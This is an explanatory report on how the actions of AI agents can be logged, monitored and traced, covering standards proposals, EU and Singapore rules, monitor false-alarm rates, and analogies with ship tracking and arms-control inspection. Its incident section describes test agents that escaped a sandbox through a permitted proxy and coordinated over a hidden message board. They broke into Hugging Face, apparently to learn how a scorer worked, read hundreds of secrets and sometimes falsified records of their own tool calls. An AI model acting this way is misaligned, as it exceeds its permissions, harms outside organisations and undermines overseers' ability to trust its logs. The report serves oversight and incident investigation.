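The two engineers, who work at Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, want the IETF to standardise such records. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a session on forming a working group. She argued that existing logs and authorisation systems each capture part of what happened, but can't be combined to show who started an action and under what authority. The IETF declined the request in July.

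AUDIT got its session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. According to the agenda, participants were to discuss the difference between logging and auditing, privacy, and uses ranging from consumers' agents to companies setting up cloud services. Half an hour was reserved for debating the scope and proposed charter, and presentations of particular solutions were not allowed. The architecture is still an individual draft, due to expire on 11 March 2027.

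Older services are a practical obstacle. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the proposed charter, expects the design to work cleanly with services that use OAuth. Many other services accept cookies or fixed keys, which have no obvious place to record a chain of delegation, and he asked for guidance on joining the records when one step uses a cookie or fixed key. Companies will also need a reason to pass the identifiers on. The booking agency in the flight example might not want the expensive ticket traced to its agent.

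### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes logs compulsory for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Three of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use.
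- **Article 19** requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to keep the logs that are under its control.
- **Article 26** puts the same duty on the deployer for the logs under its own control.

Both must keep the logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. A breach can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

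Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act describes the purposes of the logs but leaves the choice of fields to the provider and to technical standards. It doesn't mention parent agents, and a provider could probably comply for a simple system without recording them. But if a system delegates tasks, a log that omits the parent agent would do little to help anyone trace a risk to its source.

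The Act's high-risk class has two main parts. The first covers uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration. The second covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or is itself a regulated product, if that product needs an outside safety assessment.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, originally due from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products.

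### Whether a general-purpose agent is covered

Classification under the Act depends mainly on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider describes a general-purpose agent only as an assistant for office work, the agent isn't high-risk merely because somebody could use it to screen job applicants.

Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. An employer that sets up an office assistant to rank CVs could therefore become responsible for making sure it logs events properly, even though another company built it and may run it. The employer would depend on its supplier for most of the records, so it should find out what the supplier keeps before using the assistant this way.

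A system on the Annex III list isn't classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as sorting files into folders. This exception doesn't apply to systems that profile people, as one that ranks job applicants normally would.

These articles wouldn't require logs for most of the agents discussed so far, because updating a software library, refunding a customer and booking hotel rooms aren't on the list. The hotel in the example isn't the agent's provider or deployer, so it wouldn't have to record the booking even if the articles covered the agent. The Act's separate rules for developers of general-purpose models don't require a log of every tool call, though developers of the most capable models must track and report serious incidents.

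The Act regulates AI systems according to what they are used for, but an agent's potential for harm often depends on what it can access. An agent with a company's payment credentials and an open network connection can do great damage during a task that seems too ordinary to list in the law.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which IMDA published in January 2026, is written specifically for organisations that deploy agents, in any sector. Reid and colleagues list it as reputable guidance. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's access and autonomy in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train its users.

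The framework advises organisations to decide what monitoring should achieve, prioritise risky actions such as payments and database changes, and decide in advance what triggers an alert and what happens next. This advice would be useful to the travel company, whose agent is not covered by the EU's high-risk rules.

The framework is voluntary, however, so a company that keeps no logs faces no fine under it. European law will cover fewer agents but give investigators a legal right to expect a record. Combining the two approaches would probably serve the hotel best, with a duty to log that depends on what an agent can do, such as spend more than a certain amount.

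### A thousand false alerts for ten real ones

Agents produce far more records than people can read, so companies use software to pick out the suspicious ones. When harmful actions are rare, most of the records flagged by even very accurate software can be false alarms.

A hypothetical company's agents make a million tool calls a day, ten of them harmful. Its monitor detects 95% of the harmful calls and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones.

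| | Calls per day | Share flagged | Alerts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | 0.1% | About 1,000 |

Only about one in 106 of the alerts points to a real problem. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company needs about 84 hours of work a day, or more than ten full-time reviewers. Experience with approval prompts suggests that reviewers who find so few real problems would soon stop looking carefully.

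A monitor that detected every harmful call would add only one real alert every two days, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false alerts a day. Companies can reduce false alerts by running a second, more expensive check on whatever the first one flags. If the second check dismissed 99% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the real ones, reviewers would see about ten false alerts and 8.6 real ones a day. This assumes the two checks make different mistakes, which is less likely if they use the same model.

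Claude Code's auto mode reviews tool calls in two stages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the quick first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. However, the full system also missed dangerous actions more often than the first stage alone. At a million calls a day, a rate of 0.4% would mean 4,000 false alarms. Most false alarms don't reach a person, because the software prompts the agent to look for a safer way and interrupts the user only after repeated refusals. A company that wanted a human to examine every alert couldn't use this approach.

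OpenAI reports in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (2026) that it uses its most capable models to review 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. That is a much larger share than people could read, but the figure doesn't show how many alerts were correct. Reviewing whole sessions probably makes the alerts more useful, since a call that looks odd alone may make sense after the steps before it. But it also means the review may finish after the action has taken effect.

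Both companies measured their own products, mostly on programming work. Their rates may not apply to an agent that books hotels, because its harmless activity looks different and a fraudulent booking may look normal. A company can estimate its own false alarm rate by checking a sample of alerts. The detection rate is harder to estimate because it depends on the number of harmful calls that nobody has found.

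### Storage and privacy

Storing short records is cheap. At 2 kilobytes each, a million records a day take up 2 gigabytes, or about 366 gigabytes over six months. Cloud storage commonly costs two or three US cents per gigabyte a month, so keeping them would cost around ten dollars a month. If each record also includes the documents the agent read and averages 200 kilobytes, storage would cost about a thousand dollars a month, which is still much less than the wages of ten reviewers. Securing the logs and making them searchable will often cost more than storing them.

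Deleting logs early saves little money and can destroy evidence. Some of the breaches in 2026 took around four months to confirm, so the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs leaves little time to investigate. Companies could keep the short records longer and delete the documents sooner.

Privacy is a better reason to delete logs. A complete log of a personal agent's activity could hold medical details, private messages and passwords that appeared in a tool's output. An employer could use the log to watch its staff, and a thief who copied it would get all of this information.

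Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest sending the transparency log only a hash of each conversation and keeping the text elsewhere, under the company's control. The company can then delete the text when a user asks, without breaking the chain. But if the text is short and predictable, such as a yes or a no, an outsider could recover it from a plain hash by hashing each possible answer and seeing which one matches. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, provided the company keeps the number secret and deletes it with the text.

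Even a registered hash reveals that an interaction took place and when. The identifiers that join logs across organisations reveal more, including roughly how many steps a task had and who took part in the earlier ones. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose replacing the chain of names with an opaque code wherever a request leaves an organisation, or encrypting the identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them. The hotel would then see that B's booking belonged to a larger task but not who else was involved. If the booking went wrong, the hotel would need the travel company or the auditor to decode the chain, so someone has to decide in advance when they must decode it.

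## How the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and other developers were detected and traced

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each acknowledged incidents in which their AI agents had exceeded their limits. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best documented because the victim, the developer and outside investigators all published accounts of it.

### How Hugging Face noticed the attack

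OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its customers get, to measure the models' full ability. The agents broke out of their sandbox through a package proxy they were allowed to use, and got into part of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

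Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the discovery to "earlier this week", probably two to four days after the attack began on Saturday 11 July. The company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend may have slowed its response.

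Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events. The company had AI agents read it, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

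From these records, Hugging Face could reconstruct what the attacker had done and which credentials it had taken. The company also recognised that the attacker was a system of AI agents, but didn't know which model they used.

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. The agents were supposed to work separately, but from May onwards some of them used the package proxy as a message board. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes the warnings:

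| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July were unaware of the message board's existence and significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't need to stop |
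| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of the package proxy | OpenAI rebuilt the proxy, closed the known holes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed the warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

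All three warnings before the attack reached a person, so detection wasn't the main failure. Staff treated the June alert as a side effect of a test that was meant to involve hacking. In July, they treated the damaged proxy as a security fault they could repair. Someone who had seen all three warnings together would have had much better reason to stop the test.

The last delay, between the alert on 19 July and the first steps to stop the test, was only a matter of hours. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, including credentials, from OpenAI's own cloud storage.

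### Connecting the two investigations

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

On 20 July, files that OpenAI's agents had left in an account at another company linked them to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the account, and the name of an OpenAI server, while investigating the attack itself. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably involved, and announced this on 21 July.

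Neither company could easily have traced the attack alone. Hugging Face had a detailed record of it but had not publicly identified its source. The source was at OpenAI, which didn't know Hugging Face had been attacked until it read the announcement. If the agents had deleted the files in the outside account, matching the attack to its source would have taken longer.

Other victims were identified later. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its original announcement to report that the agents had also used accounts at four other services during the incident. It was still notifying the owners of affected services about two weeks after the attack ended.

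### What the agents' messages and transcripts revealed

OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based mainly on the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' reasoning.

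About 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched in these tests did not take part.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later account in which Hugging Face inferred that the agent expected to find the test's reference solutions at Hugging Face. OpenAI's first announcement gave a similar motive. But METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would disqualify anyone who had cheated, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face could tell from its log which files the agents took, but not that they had misunderstood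 the scorer.

In about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own tool calls. The falsified parts that METR saw were small, and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, adds that they were tests and easy to notice. Agents also altered some logs that they could reach, but METR and Redwood didn't see them change the source of the transcripts. This supports the advice to keep logs where agents can't edit them.

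The investigation had limits that METR states openly:

- OpenAI chose the dates under review, and nearly all the transcripts are from 7 July or later, after the early warnings.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that it removed nothing important without the report saying so.
- METR had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read the transcripts.
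- METR worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and says this affected some of its decisions about the text, though it stands by its conclusions.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It was not asked to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the public account of the missed warnings comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

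### OpenAI's changes to network access and monitoring

OpenAI removed the package proxy from this research environment and is limiting its research machines to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk tests may no longer reach the internet, directly or through another service. They can use only a service that supplies stored copies of web pages, and only when the work requires it. Separate firewalls enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network rules. The agents' code now has to run in virtual machines, which isolate it from the host computer more strongly than ordinary containers do.

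These changes address the weakness of permitted services. With two independent layers of network control, an agent that takes over one service should still face another barrier.

OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of agents' reasoning and tool calls, and aims to cover every task in which a model is connected to tools. It already reviewed almost all of its internal coding traffic, but this monitoring mainly covered staff using coding agents, and the attack came from research tests. A company can therefore monitor almost all of one kind of work and still miss its most dangerous agents.

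The new monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule may matter more than the monitors, because on 27 June a person looked at a real alert and let the test continue. Under the new rule, that person would have needed a good reason not to stop it. Research will sometimes stop for false alarms, and if this happens often, managers may come under pressure to relax the rule.

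OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used hindsight from the incident to make the monitors in its investigation better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the current monitoring benefited from the same work, its success on this incident doesn't show how well it would detect an unfamiliar one.

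### Longer delays in other incidents

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent accessed the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI knew about the incident in August, and it was reported on 10 September. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests, with the earliest cases from April. In September, Google confirmed an incident during a test in May.

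Where the table below gives only a month, the delay runs from the shortest possible to the longest.

| Incident | Start | Later event | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Attack begins, 11 July | Hugging Face discloses it, 16 July | 5 days |
| Hugging Face | Attack begins, 11 July | OpenAI connects it to its own agents and tells Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | Access, 18 June | OpenAI knows, August | 44–74 days |
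| Medicare portal | Access, 18 June | Report, 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's tests | Earliest breach, April | Public disclosure, 30 July | 91–120 days |
| Google's test | Test, May | Confirmation, September | 93–152 days |

The Hugging Face attack was probably traced fastest because it was large and the victim was monitoring its own systems. An agent that logs in once and reads a few pages leaves much less for anyone to notice.

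The delays also have different causes. In the Medicare case, between 10 and 40 of the 84 days passed after OpenAI knew. Better monitoring could help a developer find out sooner, but it can't make the developer tell anyone sooner. A legal deadline for notification could do that, as long as it starts when the developer first has good reason to suspect its agent.

Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. That admission may have led other developers to search their old records, although the dates alone don't prove it.

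The true delays are probably longer than those in the table, because the table can include only incidents that somebody has found. A breach in October that takes five months to discover would not appear in a table made in December. Small breaches, and those whose victims keep poor logs, may never appear.

The number of public cases is a poor guide to how often agents cross boundaries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation.

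### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

A controlled test can show how often agents misbehave, because the testers know how many runs had no problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of them (about 8%). If the 122 were a random sample of runs under the same conditions, the true rate would probably be between about 4% and 14%.

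The agents had internet access, and the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous activity were off. The result shows what agents may do without these protections, but the rate can't be applied to agents that customers use.

The same caution applies to most of the incidents, since they come from tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI reports from early experiments that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions used in its products. OpenAI made this measurement itself, on only one test. Even if the reduction holds more widely, it may not mean fewer incidents, because customers run far more agents than OpenAI's researchers do. If the rate were a hundred times lower, a hundred times as many comparable runs would still produce the same number of incidents.

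### The US outages of November

Later cases, such as the October breach at WorkOS, have been harder to attribute. In November, a series of failures at large American organisations led to claims that AI agents were to blame.

WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists the causes the organisations gave. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, partly because of a hidden defect in a network fix the company had begun installing in the summer. On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase blamed its banking problems on a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The National Security Agency said its classified network went offline during routine maintenance.

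Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, said AI likely caused a recent series of outages. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that he was repeating the view of someone in the technology industry, whom he didn't name. According to that person, AI programs that write and repair their own code work faster than older systems can handle. Mullin offered no records to support this. He also said that the outages were unrelated and that he was 98% certain they were not a cyberattack.

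Microsoft denied that AI agents had caused its outage, according to *"Цифровой шторм" в США*, an article in the Russian magazine Profile. The article found no direct evidence that agents had caused any of the failures. The Associated Press, citing an anonymous source, reported a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system, but its account does not connect the attack to an AI agent.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026), Senator Mark Warner argues that AI now finds security holes so quickly that companies have to repair many systems at once, which strains them. His explanation fits the failures that followed updates, but it doesn't require an agent to have acted without permission. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, thought a common cause very unlikely but couldn't rule one out.

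The companies could test Mullin's claim by checking who or what wrote each faulty change, who approved it and when it was installed. This would be easy where agents sign their changes, as GitHub's agent does, and harder where they work under an employee's account.

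## Ships, convoys and AI agents: what can be seen from outside

Outsiders couldn't tell whether AI agents had caused November's outages, because the organisations that failed held nearly all the evidence. Outsiders can often check what a ship reports about itself without the owner's help, because ships, unlike agents, are large, slow objects that can only be in one place at a time.

### What a ship reports about itself

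Most large ships carry a radio transponder for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts to other ships and to stations on shore. Its main purpose is to prevent collisions, and satellites can also pick up the signal. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets the rules. According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, three groups have had to carry AIS since the end of 2004:

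- ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages (gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume)
- cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on other voyages
- passenger ships of any size

The crew must keep AIS on at all times, except where international agreements or rules protect navigational information. A country can also exempt certain ships registered there.

According to the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center, the standard equipment for large ships broadcasts a ship's identity number, position, course and speed every 2 to 10 seconds while the ship is moving and every three minutes while it is at anchor. Every six minutes, the equipment also sends details such as the ship's name, type, size, destination and expected time of arrival.

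Each AIS position report is only 168 bits long, about as much data as 21 letters of text. It has no cryptographic signature, so a receiver can't confirm that the message came from the ship it names. A website that checks an agent's signed request therefore has better proof of the sender's identity than an AIS receiver does.

### Silent ships and false positions

Ships broadcast their own AIS data, so a crew can switch the signal off or falsify it. But a missing signal is weak evidence of wrongdoing. The Government of Canada's *Which Ships use the Automatic Identification System?* explains that international rules don't require AIS on fishing vessels, pleasure craft or warships, although national rules may. Lawful cargo ships sometimes switch AIS off too. Bomgardner, a master mariner who works for the tracking company Pole Star Global, writes that captains in the Red Sea have done this to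 keep Houthi rebels from using AIS to target them. This makes collisions more likely.

Pole Star recorded 266,119 gaps in AIS signals between January and May 2026, of which 33,045 lasted more than a week, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Pole Star Analysts* (2026). The company also counted fewer than 200 false-signal incidents a day until mid-2024, but regularly more than 400 by 2026. It sells tracking services, so it gains when customers worry about such figures. Some of the gaps probably come from crowded radio channels or poor reception.

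Independent observation can expose a false report. In 2024, the supertanker Oxis broadcast that it was anchored near an Iranian oil terminal, but satellite images showed no vessel there. Economichna Pravda's *Russia uses secret transshipment of similar tankers to complicate tracing* (2024), which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the Oxis was about 100 miles away, taking on a million barrels of Russian oil from another tanker.

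The images didn't show which of two candidate tankers had supplied the oil. Both were under US sanctions and had stopped broadcasting weeks earlier, and they had the same length, width, deck colour and pipework. Detecting a ship at a certain place by satellite is much easier than identifying it.

gCaptain's *Sanctions, Seizures, and the Limits of Maritime Visibility* argues that this is now the main difficulty in enforcing sanctions. The US Treasury can put a ship on its sanctions list if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the ship belongs there. To prosecute the operators, the government has to prove that they meant to evade sanctions, which can take months of records.

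LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Financial Times reporting, describes a more elaborate deception in the Black Sea in 2026. At least 12 sanctioned tankers from the shadow fleet, which carries sanctioned cargo outside the official shipping system, sent false positions, probably to avoid Ukrainian attacks. Six of them seemed to be in two places at once. On 27 August, the tanker Pirop sent one position near the Bosphorus and another about 800 kilometres away. The tankers probably used the same kind of device, since identical coordinates recurred and every false position carried the time 08:13.

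Even these ships briefly broadcast their real positions near the Bosphorus, which they had to do to pass through the strait. Where ships can't avoid a narrow passage, the authorities there have some power to demand a true report.

### How radar found the missing fishing fleet

Nobody can count silent ships from AIS data alone. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, counted them with radar images from 2017 to 2021. Their method had five steps:

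1. European satellites sent radar pulses towards the sea and recorded the echoes. Radar works at night and through cloud, and a metal hull usually reflects it more strongly than water does.
2. Software marked every point that was much brighter than the water around it. The test was *x* > *μ* + *nσ*, where *x* is the brightness of the point, and *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of the brightness nearby. The researchers adjusted the threshold *n* as the images changed over the years.
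3. A neural network removed false detections and estimated the length of each vessel.
4. Software compared the detections with 53 billion AIS positions. Ships move between broadcasts, so it calculated where each one had probably been when the satellite took the image. It also checked whether the lengths agreed.
5. A second kind of neural network judged whether each vessel was fishing, based on its length and on surroundings such as the water's depth and the distance to port. It was right about 90% of the time.

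A vessel that matched no AIS signal counted as "not publicly tracked". This group included 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21–30% of other vessels, such as tankers and cargo ships.

The missing vessels also distorted the map. In AIS data alone, fishing activity appears similar in Europe and Asia, but 70% of the fishing vessels detected by radar were in Asia. A count of AI agents based on registrations or signed requests would probably have the same bias, because it would mostly include agents whose operators follow the rules.

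Many of the three quarters of fishing vessels that the study found untracked have no duty to carry AIS, and others may broadcast where reception is poor, so the figure doesn't measure lawbreaking. The radar detected more than 95% of vessels over 50 metres long but missed most of those under 15 metres, and the images did not cover most of the open ocean. Small boats are the least likely to carry AIS, so Paolo and colleagues think the true share of untracked activity is higher.

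Radar can also clear people of suspicion. An earlier study led by Kroodsma, *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (2022), looked for boats that fish with very long lines of hooks. It found almost no vessels in the waters of French Polynesia or Kiribati, which suggests that no large hidden fleet was working there. AIS alone could not have supported that conclusion, because it doesn't detect ships that aren't broadcasting.

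### Convoys

A government can also learn where ships are by telling them where to go. In the Second World War, the Allies did this to protect merchant ships from German submarines. Their convoy system combined three kinds of control:

- **Permission to sail.** Naval officers at each port decided when a merchant ship could leave and which convoy it would join. The captains met before departure to receive their orders.
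- **Assigned routes.** Naval staff on shore chose each convoy's route, and changed it by radio if they thought that submarines were waiting ahead. Ships that fell behind had a separate route to follow.
- **A central plot.** Staff in London kept a chart of the convoys' positions and another of where they believed the submarines were. They worked out the submarines' positions from sightings, radio bearings and decoded German messages.

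These correspond to gating, routing and monitoring, and they supported one another. Convoys mostly kept radio silence so that submarines couldn't locate them, but the staff in London could still estimate a convoy's position because they had chosen its route and knew its speed.

Captains had good reason to accept this control because sailing alone was dangerous. Usually, only ships faster than about 15 knots sailed alone. Britain lowered that limit to 13 knots, but losses among lone ships were so heavy that it restored the old limit in 1941. The operator of an AI agent usually gets no such protection from sending its traffic through somebody else's checkpoint.

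Central control also meant that one failure could endanger many ships. Until mid-1943, German codebreakers could read many of the radio messages about convoy routes. In July 1942, naval staff in London feared an attack by German warships and ordered PQ 17, a convoy bound for the Soviet Union, to scatter. The warships never reached it, but submarines and aircraft sank about two thirds of its merchant ships. A tool gateway that holds every credential similarly concentrates risk.

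On land, a military convoy is hard to hide even if nobody has planned its route centrally. A hundred lorries spaced 50 metres apart form a column at least five kilometres long, which takes more than seven minutes to pass at 40 kilometres an hour. Heavy vehicles can use only certain roads and bridges, so one person at a river crossing can count them all.

Visibility doesn't always make it possible to intervene. The Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* reports that Russian military vessels have begun escorting shadow-fleet ships through the English Channel and the Baltic Sea. The escorts make those ships easier to notice but riskier to board.

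### A ship and an agent compared

Most of what makes ships and convoys traceable is missing for an agent:

| Property | Ship | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Position | One place at a time | The model, the software around it and its tools may run in different countries |
| Speed | Often about 15 knots | A request can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second |
| Copying | A new ship takes a shipyard many months | A new copy can start in seconds if computing power is available |
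| Lasting identity | An IMO number that stays with the hull for life | None by nature, since the model, instructions and memory can all change |
| Passage through fixed points | Straits, canals and ports | No fixed route, though it has to use network links and often needs accounts |
| Independent sensors | Radar, cameras and people on shore | No general detector, though services can log the requests they receive |

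A new name does little to hide a ship. LB.ua reports that more than 30 shadow-fleet tankers took new names in the summer of 2026. An investigator could still follow each one by its hull and IMO number.

Speed makes an even larger difference. If a ship travelling at 15 knots switches off AIS, searchers know that a day later it is still within 360 nautical miles of its last position. That circle covers about 407,000 square nautical miles, but coastlines and likely destinations rule out much of it. The satellites in the fishing study passed over each stretch of coastal water about every six days. In that time, the ship could travel at most 2,160 nautical miles, so the next images might well include it.

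Searchers can't draw such a circle around an agent, because it can contact servers in Europe, Asia and South America within seconds while the machine it runs on stays where it is. An observer who checked every six days could have missed the entire July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted three days.

Unlike a ship, an agent may also be running as a thousand copies. If someone shuts down 999 of them, the remaining one may be able to start the rest again. But running the copies takes computing power, which comes from machines that somebody owns.

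### What stays in one place

An agent depends on physical equipment and on businesses that keep records. Each of them can reveal something about it:

| What remains | Who can observe it | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Their makers, sellers and owners | How many an organisation has | What they are computing |
| Data centres | Anyone with satellite images, and the power company | Where they are, their size and their electricity use | Whose programs run inside |
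| Network links | Network operators | Which addresses exchange data, when and how much | The contents, if encrypted |
| Accounts | The service that issued them | What each account did | Whether a person or an agent was using it |
| Payments | Banks, card companies and sellers | Which account paid for a machine or service | What the buyer did with it |

These are the closest equivalents to straits and ports, because a large group of agents can hardly avoid all of them. But most of this evidence is private. Anyone who can buy a satellite image can check a ship's position, but only a cloud company knows which customer rented a given machine. An investigator doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but does need the company's, or the legal power to demand its records.

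### Inspecting chips and data centres

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre name three possible ways for governments to check each other's military AI: allowing intrusive inspections, regulating features visible from outside (such as a drone's size and weight), and restricting computing hardware. An agent in a data centre has no visible body to regulate, so only inspections and hardware limits apply to it.

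*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare any training run above a certain amount of computation before starting it. AI companies, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint body would compare the records with lists of chips and other evidence, and ask for access if it found a discrepancy.

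To check a declared run, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, how busy they are, how much traffic passes between them and what they are computing. Daley warns that the answers could also reveal military work, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Governments would therefore withhold some information, and the other side, still in doubt, would ask for more.

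Daley proposes monitoring systems that give inspectors the evidence they need without revealing other secrets. The monitored country could verify what the inspectors collected and kept. Chips might help by producing cryptographic proof of how their owners had used them, without disclosing the details. He says that nobody yet knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

Technology also cannot determine how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspection.

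Daley's proposal covers training because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of power, which makes it visible. Agents use models that are already trained, and their requests go through the same data centres as those of ordinary chatbots. An inspector could measure total computing without learning how much of it served agents.

### Inspecting only the dangerous part

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes a different approach. Mittelsteadt looks for ways to prove that AI doesn't control a particular function of a military system, such as a drone's decision to fire. Four of his mechanisms could be tried on agents, though their prospects are mixed.

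**Verification zones.** Inspectors would examine only the part of a drone that controls its weapon and trace where that part's instructions come from. The rest of the drone could stay secret, and the inspectors would assume it contains AI. The drone would fail inspection if an instruction to fire could come from the secret part.

This idea suits agents well. An inspector could check that a shop's payment system accepts large refunds only after a person has approved them, without examining the model. But the inspection would cover only that shop and would have to be repeated whenever the shop changed its payment system.

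**Hardware inspections.** Inspectors would look for AI chips in a drone and find out which parts of it the chips control. If the drone has to work without a connection, the absence of such chips is some evidence that AI does not control it. Their absence from an office computer is much weaker evidence, because an agent on that computer can send its requests to a model in a distant data centre.

Inspectors would compare the hash of an agent's software with that of the approved version, which would reveal changes to the program. But an agent running the same software can behave very differently if it receives new instructions or reads a malicious web page.

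**Radiation monitoring.** Electronic equipment gives off faint radiation as it runs code. A sensor attached to the drone could learn the normal pattern and report deviations. This would probably be much harder in a data centre, where thousands of chips run jobs that change constantly and belong to many customers.

Mittelsteadt presents these as possibilities for engineers to investigate, and says that the mechanisms need more research to establish whether they are practical.

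### Encryption, small models and rented machines

The volume of encrypted traffic is still visible but may reveal little. If a thousand agents each send a model 100 kilobytes of text every ten seconds, they send 10 megabytes a second in total, about as much as a dozen high-definition video streams. In a large data centre, nobody would notice them from the volume alone.

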